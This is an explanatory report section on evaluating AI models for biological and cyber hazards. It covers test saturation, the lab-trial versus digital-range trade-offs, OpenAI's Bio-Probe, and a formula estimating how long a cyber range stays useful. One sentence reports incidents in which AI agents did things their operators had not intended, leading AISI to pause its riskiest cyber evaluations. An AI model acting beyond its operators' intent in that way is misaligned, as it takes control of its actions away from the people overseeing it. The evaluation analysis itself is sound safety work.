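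### Are biology evaluations harder than cyber ones?

The Financial Times reported in September 2026 that risks are harder to assess in bioscience than in cybersecurity, according to Semafor's *Experts warn of threats of AI bioterrorism* (2026). OODA Loop's *‘All it will take is one screw-up’* says this is because evaluators can test cyber skills in digital environments.

Cyber results deserve more trust than biological ones because a model that takes over a test network has carried out the attack, whereas a model can write a convincing laboratory plan that nobody could make work. Experts at a January 2026 meeting listed three further obstacles in biology: the data are uncertain, results vary with place and environment, and laboratory work depends on practical knowledge that is hard to write down (Federation of American Scientists, 2026).

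Biology evaluations do not necessarily take longer to build than cyber ones. AISI spent up to eight months on its hardest cyber range, while the laboratory trial of 153 novices took at most about ten months from design to publication. Much biology testing takes place on computers. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes a test by Sequitur Research in which GPT-6.2 Astra had to carry out a simulated laboratory workflow with harmless organisms.

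Digital tests can also cause delays. For example, an incident led AISI to pause its riskiest cyber evaluations. AISI says the incident was one of several across the sector in which agents did things their operators had not intended.

Cyber evaluations' main advantage is that they are quick to repeat. Evaluators can restore a range and run it on a new model within days, while a laboratory trial needs new participants and another eight weeks of work. Ho and Berg considered laboratory studies too expensive to repeat for every model and suggested running them at regular intervals, such as every six months. Developers would then have to rely on computer-based tests for any model released between trials.

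### How long an evaluation stays useful

Ho and Berg's June 2025 analysis found that most public biology test sets became too easy within about two years. In early 2023, models mostly scored below human experts on these sets. Two years later, they scored above the experts and close to the maximum on most of them. The main exception was the Virology Capabilities Test, where models still had room to improve. Multiple-choice tests made up about 40% of Anthropic's biology evaluations, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's.

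The older sets can only have become less informative since then. In 2026, some models had perfect scores on two of the three tasks even in ABC-Bench, which is much more demanding. By late 2026 OpenAI was also using a different kind of test, Bio-Probe. Turner reports that OpenAI built it from 21 unpublished experimental results collected from seven academics. The model has to estimate how likely each experiment was to support a given hypothesis.

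Bio-Probe needs little writing because it uses unpublished experiments that academics had already done, and models can't have read the answers. But 21 results are too few to distinguish models of similar ability. Once the academics publish their results, new models could have read them, so OpenAI would need a steady supply of new results.

Public cyber tests became too easy just as fast. On capture-the-flag challenges, models' success rate rose from 6% to over 75% within twenty months, according to figures that Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues cite. David Slater, a co-founder of the security company Armadin, said its agents had beaten every public cyber benchmark within four weeks (Constantin, 2026, *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing the tests*). Slater has a commercial interest because Armadin sells AI-based security testing, but the rise in success rates is consistent with his claim.

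A saturated hazard evaluation can still help show that weaker models lack dangerous capabilities, and a high score can justify a decision such as adding safeguards. Anthropic strengthened the safeguards on Claude Opus 4 because it could no longer rule out that the model would help someone make a weapon, and Ho and Berg thought this was largely justified. But the same test can't then measure how much more dangerous the next model is.

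The remaining useful life of a cyber range can be estimated before anyone builds it. Suppose the range would take a human *R* times as long as the longest tasks that models can complete on the day the project starts. If that length doubles every *D* months and the range takes *B* months to build, models will catch up after *D* × log₂*R* months, which leaves:

useful life = *D* × log₂*R* − *B*

The table uses AISI's February 2026 estimate of a 4.7-month doubling time and the earlier estimate of 34 weeks for one range. Having a builder already under contract would save 12 of those weeks. The last column assumes faster progress, with one doubling every three months.

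| Length of the range compared with models' limit at the start | Useful months, built in 34 weeks | Useful months, built in 22 weeks | Useful months, built in 34 weeks with faster progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | None | 2.4 | None |
| 10 times | 7.8 | 10.6 | 2.1 |
| 30 times | 15.2 | 18.0 | 6.9 |

A range that is ten times longer than current models can complete when building starts will be useful for about as long as it took to build. With the middle row's figures, a project would have to commission the next range on the day the current one is finished to always have a useful one. Each month saved in building adds a month of use, and doubling the length of the range adds 4.7 months. But a longer range needs more builders to finish in the same 34 weeks, and its human trials take longer.
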